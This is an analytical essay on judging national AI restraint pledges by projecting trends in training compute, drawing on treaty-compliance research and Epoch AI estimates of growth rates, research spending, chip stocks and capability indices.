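# Using trends in AI training compute as a baseline for judging national AI pledges

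## Why a pledge needs a baseline

A national AI pledge is a commitment about AI development that a state sets for itself. Other states later review how well it has kept that commitment. The pledges discussed here are promises of restraint, in which a government promises that its country will train smaller AI models than it otherwise might. Judging such a pledge requires a baseline, which is an estimate of what the country's AI development would have been without the pledge.

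Suppose a state's largest AI model took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and its government pledges that for three years nobody in the country will use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. Suppose also that its developers expand about as fast as the world's leading companies have, using five times as much computation each year. After three years, their largest model will take 125 times as much computation, or 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, which is an eighth of the limit. Inspectors will find no violation, but the pledge is empty, meaning that the state would have met it without changing anything.

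The best-known system of self-set pledges is the Paris Agreement on climate change. *The Paris Agreement Compliance Mechanism* (Ibrahim, Maljean-Dubois and Owley, 2021) explains that countries determine their own commitments under the agreement, and that its main mandatory elements are reporting requirements. Several writers have asked whether AI could have something similar. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* says that letting states set their own targets brings more of them in, but also lets them promise too little when they expect no consequences. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) therefore proposes a hybrid system, arguing that imposed goals do not raise participation and that full autonomy in setting goals does not produce results.

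Concern for reputation gives states more reason to write loose pledges. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. If that is right, a state that writes a loose enough pledge can get credit for compliance without changing its plans, so it has no need to cheat.

### Compliance and depth

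In the 1990s, political scientists argued over the same problem in treaties on arms, trade and pollution. One group, which its critics called the "managerial" school, found that states mostly comply with their agreements under very little threat of punishment. It concluded that future cooperation should rely much less on enforcement than on managing problems as they come up, with clearer rules, technical help and more transparency.

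Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They described a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and counts the mistakes. Both orchestras make few, so she decides rehearsals are a waste of money. But she hasn't checked the programme, and the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

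States choose their treaties in much the same way, and they rarely put much effort into negotiating one they expect to break. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that states would honour almost any agreement, or that they sign only the agreements that are easy to honour. Counting violations does not show which explanation is right. The problem is worse for a self-set pledge, because a treaty at least involves another party who can push for more.

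To interpret a compliance record, one has to know how much change the commitment required. Downs and colleagues called this the depth of cooperation. Ideally, depth would measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation an agreement captures, but nobody knows what perfect cooperation would yield. They instead defined it as how far a treaty requires states "to depart from what they would have done in its absence". For a treaty on tariffs or pollution, depth is the required reduction from the level that would have existed without the treaty. For an AI pledge, it is the distance between the promised level and the baseline, so the state with the 10²⁷ limit complied perfectly with a pledge of zero depth.

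The paper uses a simple model to explain why shallow agreements are common. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them together. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from secretly cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so larger cuts require a threat of heavier retaliation. In the paper's numerical example, a 5 percent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. The largest cut that any threat can sustain, even permanent retaliation, is about 37 percent. States that are unwilling to punish each other will therefore agree to small cuts and comply with them.

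Some Cold War arms treaties seem to have required little change from what the two sides already planned. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II cut the number of launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat saw a "remarkable compatibility" between its limits and the two sides' existing plans. A similar argument has been made about the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since most of the cutbacks came before states had ratified it.

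The managerial school had a better answer to this than the orchestra story suggests. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) accepted that treaties suit the states that sign them, and saw this as a sign of good design. They thought that where violations are endemic, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the parties' interests. They presented the general tendency to comply as a working assumption that nobody could verify statistically, and gave reasons for holding it. Governments would need time and effort to recalculate their interests every time a rule applied, bureaucracies follow rules by habit, and officials feel bound by what their country has signed. Negotiation can change what a state believes is in its interests. And a loose first agreement may be "the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem".

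An AI pledge that requires no change in its first round could still create the reporting habits that lead to a later pledge requiring substantial change. The Montreal Protocol partly supports this, since the parties signed it in 1987 and tightened its terms in London in 1990. A baseline can't measure this later effect, because it only shows whether the promised level differs from the expected one during the period under review.

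The two camps are closer on the narrower question of whether compliance proves effect than their dispute implies. Chayes and Chayes themselves distinguished compliance from effectiveness. They noted that members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully within the catch limits their commission had agreed, but those limits were so generous that whale numbers collapsed anyway. They still thought compliance was a fair first approximation of effectiveness for most treaties, because states usually write treaties to change behaviour. That reason is much weaker for pledges that each state drafts alone.

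Later research has not made a treaty's influence easy to measure. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, reviewed the field and found that almost all studies face the same problem: states choose which treaties to join. She called the available remedies "highly imperfect". One common research design compares states that ratified a treaty with states that did not, but so few countries train the largest AI models that an AI pledge would leave almost no comparison group. More recently, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* found exceptions only for trade and finance treaties and for treaties with enforcement mechanisms. A voluntary AI pledge would fall under neither exception, which is a reason to ask for evidence of depth before giving any credit for compliance.

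### Training compute as the thing to measure

A baseline needs a quantity to follow, and for AI the usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which Our World in Data defines as equivalent to a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and its GPT-4 of 2023 at 2 × 10²⁵.

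Most attention goes to frontier models, those among the largest by training compute when released, but the cut-off varies. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top 10 at release, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) bases its growth figure of 5× a year for language models on the top 5.

One attraction of compute is that outsiders can count it, at least roughly, even when a developer publishes no total. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. Where the design of the model is known, an analyst can multiply the number of its parameters (the adjustable values inside it) by the number of training examples it processed, and then by six. Otherwise the analyst works from the hardware. OpenAI's ImageGPT, for example, took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Real training runs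 fall well short of peak speed, so Epoch assumed 30 percent of it:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI maintains a database of more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950, which tracks training compute among other data. A state cannot easily rewrite two decades of public estimates to make a new pledge look better. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds some practical advantages of compute: outsiders can detect large amounts of it, suppliers can withhold it, and only a few firms make the chips. Regulators already use training compute, for instance in the EU AI Act, which sets one threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

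Compute is worth restraining because it is linked to what models can do. In 2024 Epoch called it the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* favors thresholds based directly on capabilities, but treats compute as a useful proxy until those mature. The link is loose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, using about a fifth of the training compute. That gap is as large as a year of growth in the trend. Finke argues that even an agreement limiting compute to below the amounts in common use would not pause AI development, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. A compute baseline can therefore show that a state held back an input, but not how much capability it held back.

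### Status quo or trend

Nobody can observe how much compute a country would have reached without its pledge. Downs and colleagues faced the same problem with tariffs and missiles, and suggested two substitutes for cases where no trustworthy theoretical estimate exists. The status-quo baseline holds the level constant from the day of signing, and the trend baseline continues the yearly rate of change from before the signing. Projecting training compute at its past growth rate is a trend baseline, and Epoch recommended its 2024 figure of 4× to 5× a year as a starting point for expectations, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

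For slow-moving quantities, an assessor could use either the status quo or the trend as the baseline and reach much the same view of a pledge. Suppose some pollutant grows by 2 percent a year and a state promises to bring it 10 percent below the signing-day level within three years. That is a cut of 10 percent from the status quo and about 15 percent from the trend.

Training compute follows a very different pattern. Suppose a second state, close to the frontier, also promises to keep every training run at or below 10²⁷ FLOP for three years. Its largest run at signing used 10²⁶ FLOP.

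| Years after signing | Status-quo baseline (FLOP) | Trend baseline at 5× a year (FLOP) | Cut from the trend under a 10²⁷ limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | none |
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | none |
| 2 | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 60% |
| 3 | 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 92% |

By the third year the two baselines differ by a factor of 125 and give opposite verdicts. Measured against the status quo, the pledge is no restraint at all, because it lets the state's largest run grow up to tenfold. Measured against the trend, the state has given up 92 percent of the compute its largest run would have used. The same wording did not restrain the first state, so the depth of a pledge can't be judged from its text without knowing what the country would otherwise have done.

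On the trend baseline, this state reaches 10²⁷ FLOP about 17 months after signing, so the limit does not constrain it before then. Reviewers would find full compliance after one year, but they could not yet tell whether the government intended to keep its pledge.

For a quantity that multiplies every year, the past trend is a better estimate of what would have happened without a pledge than a flat line, which assumes that developers would have stopped increasing their compute on the day of the signature. It is still a weak estimate, and Downs and colleagues described both as "quite crude". The treaties at the end of the Cold War, which eliminated whole classes of missiles and cut nuclear warheads by 40 percent, look like large concessions by either standard. But the earlier trend in Soviet weapons production belonged to a political system that no longer existed, and they doubted that it showed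 much about what would have happened without the treaties. A compute trend has the same weakness. If a state announced a limit shortly before its AI companies ran out of money, the old growth rate would make the limit look like a large sacrifice, even though growth would probably have slowed anyway.

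## Choose the quantity the baseline will follow

The examples so far limit a country's largest single training run. A government could also base its pledge on the average of the country's five or ten largest runs, all the compute its developers use for research, its stock of AI chips, or how well its models perform. These quantities often rise together, but one can fall while another rises. In 2025 OpenAI trained its new flagship model with less compute than the previous one, while its spending on research compute nearly doubled.

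### The largest run

A limit on the largest training run is easy to write because compliance depends on one number, the compute used in that run. Outsiders can check this number better for some developers than for others. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as "confident" for several models from China's DeepSeek, which publishes those models for anyone to download. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is only "speculative", and it has none for Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. To find undisclosed large runs, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weaker models known to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP. This search can miss a large run that produced a mediocre model, and it will miss one that produced no public model.

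GPT-5 shows how misleading the largest run can be even when the estimates are roughly right. OpenAI had usually given each whole-number generation of GPT about 100 times the training compute of the last. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5, released that February. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a run of 90 to 165 days. With middle values, and chips again working at 30 percent of their peak speed, that gives:

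63,000 chips × 122 days × 86,400 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about a third as much.

The main reason was a change in which stage of training benefited most from extra compute. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Until recently, most of them used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed post-training methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more post-training data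 than it had, and Anthropic's models were outperforming its own at coding.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also cites a shortage of chips as a reason the old pattern stopped. Continuing it would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, thought this would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

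None of these reasons involves restraint. But suppose a country's only large developer had followed the same path, and the country's government had signed a pledge on the day GPT-4.5 came out. At 5× a year, the trend baseline for August would be about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The new model's training compute would be 85 percent below that, and reviewers might credit the government with a deep cut. Yet OpenAI's actual spending on research compute, which includes final training runs, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

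An assessor could also make the opposite mistake by starting the baseline from GPT-5. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale the new methods. If it did, that baseline would be too low, and a government that held its developer back might get no credit.

The largest training run in the United States as a whole did not shrink, because xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after training it with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Grok 4, which set the national maximum, was not the best model at the time, and the largest run often did not produce the best model. Grok 4 had used more than twenty times GPT-4's compute, while Epoch noted in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

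Averaging the top 5 or top 10 runs makes the line less dependent on one company's choices. But it requires more of the same uncertain estimates, and few countries have ten large runs to average. A government can also meet a pledge on an average by concentrating its resources. Suppose five developers each train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The government then pools their chips so that one trains with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the other four with only 10²⁵ each. The ordinary mean barely changes, at 1.08 × 10²⁶. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, falls by 78 percent, even though the country's largest run is now five times as large as before.

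### Everything around the final run

Before a final training run, developers experiment at smaller scales, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) at three companies.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
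| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI total comes from newspaper reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and a total of $5 billion. If the company had spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and final runs would account for about 7 percent of it.

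MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, since a developer pays for a model some months before releasing it. They then estimated the cost of each model's training compute. Z.ai's GLM-4.5, for example, took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A chip running at 25 percent of a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second would need about 4.9 million hours, which would cost roughly $10 million at $2 an hour. They ran this calculation 50,000 times with different values for chip efficiency and price to see how much the result varied.

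The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final training runs depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. One of them, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of the company's final-run total, and its training might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent. These percentages measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, all three companies spent most of the money on things other than final runs, despite differing greatly in size and business.

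A pledge that caps single runs would not limit any of that other work. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, projected that by the end of 2027 one Microsoft site in Wisconsin could do more than 225 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. Those runs would total nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, but none would exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run. A developer could also train one model just under the limit and use it to write training data for the next. Epoch raises the question of whether the second model's total should include the first model's compute, but does not answer it.

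A developer's whole research compute would capture these activities, but outsiders seldom see it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five American developers in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Google DeepMind's range is wider, from 1 to 2.5 million, because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips between the lab and its other operations.

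OpenAI is the best-documented case because it has disclosed how much electrical power its chips draw. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into H100-equivalents using Nvidia's sales mix, and checks the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bills. For the end of 2025, the power method gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the billing method gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, they give 384,000 and 506,000 respectively. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew about 4.5× in 2025 by the power method and about 3.2× by the billing method. A baseline needs a growth rate, and compounding these two rates over three years gives results that differ by nearly a factor of three.

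These totals also include inference, the running of finished models for customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Anthropic, by Epoch AI's reading of press reports, spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference. A government that had promised to hold research compute steady could let its developers relabel research as inference. The two are already hard to tell apart, because in reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, a model spends much of its time generating answers for the system to grade. Reviewers would need access to a developer's internal accounts to separate research from inference.

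### Chips

A country's stock of AI chips is an even broader measure. Chips are physical goods that a few firms sell in bulk, so sales records and customs data can be used to count them without the developers' help. The count should be in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power, because a state that had promised only to limit the number of its chips could replace old ones with better ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the number of Google TPU chips shipped rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power shipped doubled.

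The weakness of this measure is that most AI chips are not used for frontier research. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity for all its research, training and inference, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. If a country has a similar mix, its government could freeze the total stock and still let its frontier developers double their compute by moving chips from advertising systems and other cloud customers. The pledge would restrict the industry as a whole, perhaps severely, without limiting the largest models.

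### What the models can do

A government could also promise to limit capabilities directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models released at different times. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

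The compute gap is much wider, as a few models from 2025 show:

| Model | Country | Month in 2025 | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

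DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5. At a growth rate of 5× a year, a sixteenfold gap equals about 20 months, nearly three times the average lag on the index. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but if the true number were half as large, the gap would still be about 15 months.

Part of the explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that achieve the same performance with less compute. A developer with few chips can invent these methods or copy them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that invention favours poorer developers. Testing a new method takes compute, the richest companies pay the highest salaries, and some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Copying is quick, though. Several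 other developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, in some cases using several times less compute. But the leaders can copy too, especially from rivals who publish their models.

The other part is distillation, in the loose sense of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which helps whoever is behind. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, perhaps 100 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with only about 4 billion. The savings are hard to measure. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but not all of that saving came from distillation. Distillation also works less well for smaller models. R1 scores 79.8 percent on the AIME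 mathematics test, while versions distilled into models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters score 72.6 and 28.9 percent.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, and that compute remains the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. The table seems to support this, since the Chinese developers came close with so little compute but stayed behind.

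A follower's capabilities therefore depend partly on other countries' compute, which makes its pledge harder to judge by capabilities. A state that trails the frontier could stop increasing the size of its largest training run, and its models could still improve for another year through methods and model outputs from abroad. If the leading companies instead denied outsiders access to their best models, the state might fall further behind without changing its own policy. A capability baseline would have to predict both the gains from borrowing and the effects of losing access.

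A baseline that follows capabilities would also have to specify which ones count. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated its results as the end of an American lead that observers had put at six to 12 months. The news site The Decoder reported that K3 came first in a front-end coding ranking but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved almost 90 percent. British and American government evaluators found it significantly below the newest frontier models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Depending on the measure, a reviewer that month could have reported that the gap had closed, that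 it was wide, or that China was still on its earlier trend.

Capability is the easiest of these measures for the public to verify when a model is released, because anyone with access can test it, but it is useless for secret models. A government could meet a capability pledge by keeping its strongest model for internal use or by releasing a weakened version. It could also choose an easy target. For example, a country seven months behind the frontier could promise not to pass today's frontier for the next six months, and would probably keep that promise without changing its plans.

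### Matching the quantity to the pledge

Training compute is a better baseline than its loose link with capability might suggest, mainly because the alternatives have such short records. Epoch's estimates of whole-developer compute cover three year-ends and five companies, all American. Public figures on how compute is split between final training runs and other research cover three companies for about a year each. The ECI comparison between China and the United States begins in 2023. A trend fitted to so few points can easily be wrong, while estimates of compute for individual training runs go back decades. Governments also have some control over compute, since they can tell a developer to use fewer chips but can't dictate its score on a capability index.

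If a state promises not to train models above a certain size, the baseline should follow its largest training run, because that is what the promise restricts. The wording has to cover post-training and specify how to treat models trained on data from a larger model. Reviewers should also ask for research compute, because a small run in a year of rising research spending, as with GPT-5, is a sign that the developer changed its methods.

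For a promise to slow AI development in general, the baseline needs to follow research compute itself. At present, reviewers can measure this only if the government lets them see its developers' accounts, so a first pledge might have to be a promise to report, with limits added once there are a few years of data. The chip stock suits a promise about building data centres. It also puts a rough ceiling on the other quantities, because developers cannot train on chips they cannot get.

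If a state promises to limit a specific dangerous ability in its models, such as carrying out cyberattacks, compute is too indirect a measure and a general index is too broad. Kimi K3's uneven results are a good reason to test that ability directly. The average compute of the top 5 or top 10 runs is a poor target for a pledge because no single developer controls it. But one unusual model affects the average less, so it gives a steadier estimate of how fast the largest runs would have grown.

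## Fit a growth rate to past training runs

To project a country's largest training run, an assessor needs a starting level and a growth rate. The examples so far used Epoch AI's rate of 5× a year without explaining how it was estimated. Analysts estimate such a rate by fitting a line to the training compute of past models, and different choices of models and dates give rates from 3.3× to 9.5× a year. After three years, projections at those two rates differ by a factor of 24.

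### From a list of models to a yearly rate

An analyst starts with a list of models, their release dates and estimates of their training compute. They then keep only the models that met the chosen frontier cut-off on the day they were released, even if larger models soon overtook them.

Because compute grows by multiplication, the next step is to take its logarithm, which turns steady growth into a straight line:

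log₁₀ C = a + b × t

C is training compute and t is the date in years. A regression finds the values of a and b that minimise the squared gaps between the line and the models. The slope b is the number of powers of ten that compute gains each year, so the yearly growth rate is g = 10ᵇ. The projection is then:

C(t) = C(0) × gᵗ

Here C(0) is the level at the start of the pledge and t counts the years since then.

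Ten models are enough to show the procedure. The table lists GPT-3 and every later model that set a new record for training compute in Epoch AI's data on notable models, which run to September 2025. The last column gives each model's value on a regression line fitted to all ten.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Fitted line (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
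| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Aug 2021 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| FLAN 137B | Google | Sep 2021 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Minerva | Google | Jun 2022 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | Nov 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
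| Grok 3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |

The slope is 0.68, which gives a growth rate of about 4.8× a year. A line drawn from GPT-3 to Grok 4 would give only 4.2×, because GPT-3 used almost twice as much compute as the fitted value for its date. The regression depends less on any single model, but it has so few points that leaving out the two xAI models lowers the rate to 4.4×.

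GPT-3 lies above the fitted line, so if an assessor in 2020 had used its training compute as C(0), every later value would have been almost twice as high as in a projection from the line. An assessor therefore has to state the baseline's starting point as well as its growth rate.

Epoch AI expects its "confident" compute estimates to be right within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Errors scattered evenly over the period largely cancel out in the slope. An error at either end changes the slope more than one in the middle, and estimates for the newest frontier models are often the least certain.

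### Several defensible lines

Epoch AI's 2024 study of training compute used 333 estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counted as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, set a new best result on a recognised benchmark, was historically important or had many users. A single trend line fitted to all the estimates gives compute growth of 4.1× a year.

Epoch used bootstrapping to check how much this rate depended on which models were in the list. It drew 1,000 new lists of the same size at random from the original, with some models repeated and others left out, and fitted the line again to each. The middle 90 percent of the resulting rates ran from 3.7× to 4.6×.

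The study repeated the fit for several other groups of models. The last row of the table uses Epoch's newer figures, with the rate from its November 2026 dashboard and the interval from its mid-2026 summary.

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth a year | Interval | Growth over three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All notable models | 2010 – May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 | 69× |
| Top 10 | 2010 – May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 | 149× |
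| Top 10, without AlphaGo | about 2018 – May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 | 74× |
| Top 10, with AlphaGo | about 2018 – May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1 | 36× |
| Notable language models | Jun 2017 – May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 | 857× |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 – May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 | 125× |
| Top 5 language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6 | 125× |

The common summary of this research, "fourfold since 2010", describes only the growth rate for all notable models. Many of those models are small. Within a month in early 2025, Nvidia released Eagle 2, trained with 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, and xAI released Grok 3, trained with more than 7,000 times as much. In Epoch AI's later fit to 428 notable models, the release date explains only 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. A trend fitted to such a mixed group is a poor guide to the size of a country's largest training run.

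For the top 10 models, training compute grew 5.3× a year from 2010. The choice of 10 hardly affects this figure, as Epoch AI found rates between 5.15× and 5.44× for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20. The rule for choosing frontier models matters much more. In an earlier paper, Epoch counted models that were unusually large compared with others from the same two-year window. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives 3.7× a year because it includes more low-compute models.

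Training compute for language models at first grew much faster than for other models because developers were scaling them up from a low base. Around the release of GPT-3, they became among the largest models of any kind. After that, compute for the top 10 language models grew about 5× a year, although Epoch thought the evidence was also consistent with 7×. A country catching up with the frontier may see similarly fast growth for a time, which is one reason to fit separate rates for countries such as China.

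Growth rates for single companies are less certain. The best estimate for OpenAI's top models was 5.3× a year, with an interval from 2.5× to 10.2×. For its five flagship GPT models alone, the estimate was 10.9×, with an interval from 4× to 63×. If one developer dominates a country's AI industry, that company's history will usually be too short to estimate the rate from.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts growth in training compute for frontier models at 4× to 6× a year since 2010. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve hand-picked models, from the image-recognition network AlexNet of 2012 to an estimate for 2026, and gets about 3.5× a year. Its first and last points alone imply nearly 5× a year, so the choice of models in between must be lowering the slope.

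The bootstrap intervals do not account for these choices. The lower bound for the top 10 since 2010 is 4.9×, which is also the upper bound for the top 10 since 2018. Each interval reflects only how well one line fits one set of models, not the possibility that the analyst should have used the other set. A government that wants its pledge to look deep could cite 5.3×, and a critic could cite 3.3× from the same respectable study.

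### Looking for a break in the trend

The choice between 5.3× and 4.2× depends on whether the growth of frontier models slowed around 2018. To test this, Epoch AI compared a single straight line with more flexible shapes, including a line whose slope changes at some date and one that can also jump at that date. Epoch tried different break dates and kept the best one that left at least ten models on each side.

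A more flexible shape always fits past data at least as well, so the comparison has to penalise flexibility. Epoch used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

In this formula, k is the number of values the analyst estimates, n is the number of models, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted shape. A lower score is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence for the shape with the lower score.

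Epoch ran the comparison with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind programs that learned to play the board game Go. Most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. They used so much compute for 2017 that including them makes the trend steeper before that year and flatter afterwards.

| Shape of the trend (top 10) | BIC with AlphaGo | Recent growth with AlphaGo | BIC without AlphaGo | Recent growth without AlphaGo |
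| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | 239.3 | 5.3× | 222.4 | 5.3× |
| Bend | 201.4 | 3.3× | 201.5 | 4.2× |
| Bend and jump | 195.1 | 4.4× | 203.2 | 4.8× |

Both broken lines fit much better than the single line, with or without the AlphaGo models, and in every bootstrap sample. The recent growth rate depends on which kind of break the analyst allows. With the AlphaGo models included, the study's text gives 3.3× as the best fit, but its scores are better for the version with a jump, which gives 4.4×.

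Epoch also tested each shape's predictions by fitting it to nine-tenths of the data and measuring the error on the remaining tenth. Without the AlphaGo models, the average squared error was 0.53 for the single line, 0.51 for the bend and 0.54 for the bend with a jump. The evidence for some kind of slowdown is strong, but allowing for one barely improves predictions within the period. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

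For notable models as a whole, the single line had the best score. Some bootstrap samples put a bend so late that only a few models remained after it, and the upper end of the interval for recent growth exceeded 100,000× a year. An assessor who fits a separate line to the last year or two of data also risks estimating growth from too few models.

*Summary of Scaling AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also describes slower growth for the largest models after the 2010s. The underlying study, by Andrew Lohn, analysed Epoch's data, so it adds less support than a study of separate data would. Epoch tentatively suggested that growth slowed because AI experiments before 2018 had been small compared with the hardware already available, which let developers scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at around 10²² FLOP.

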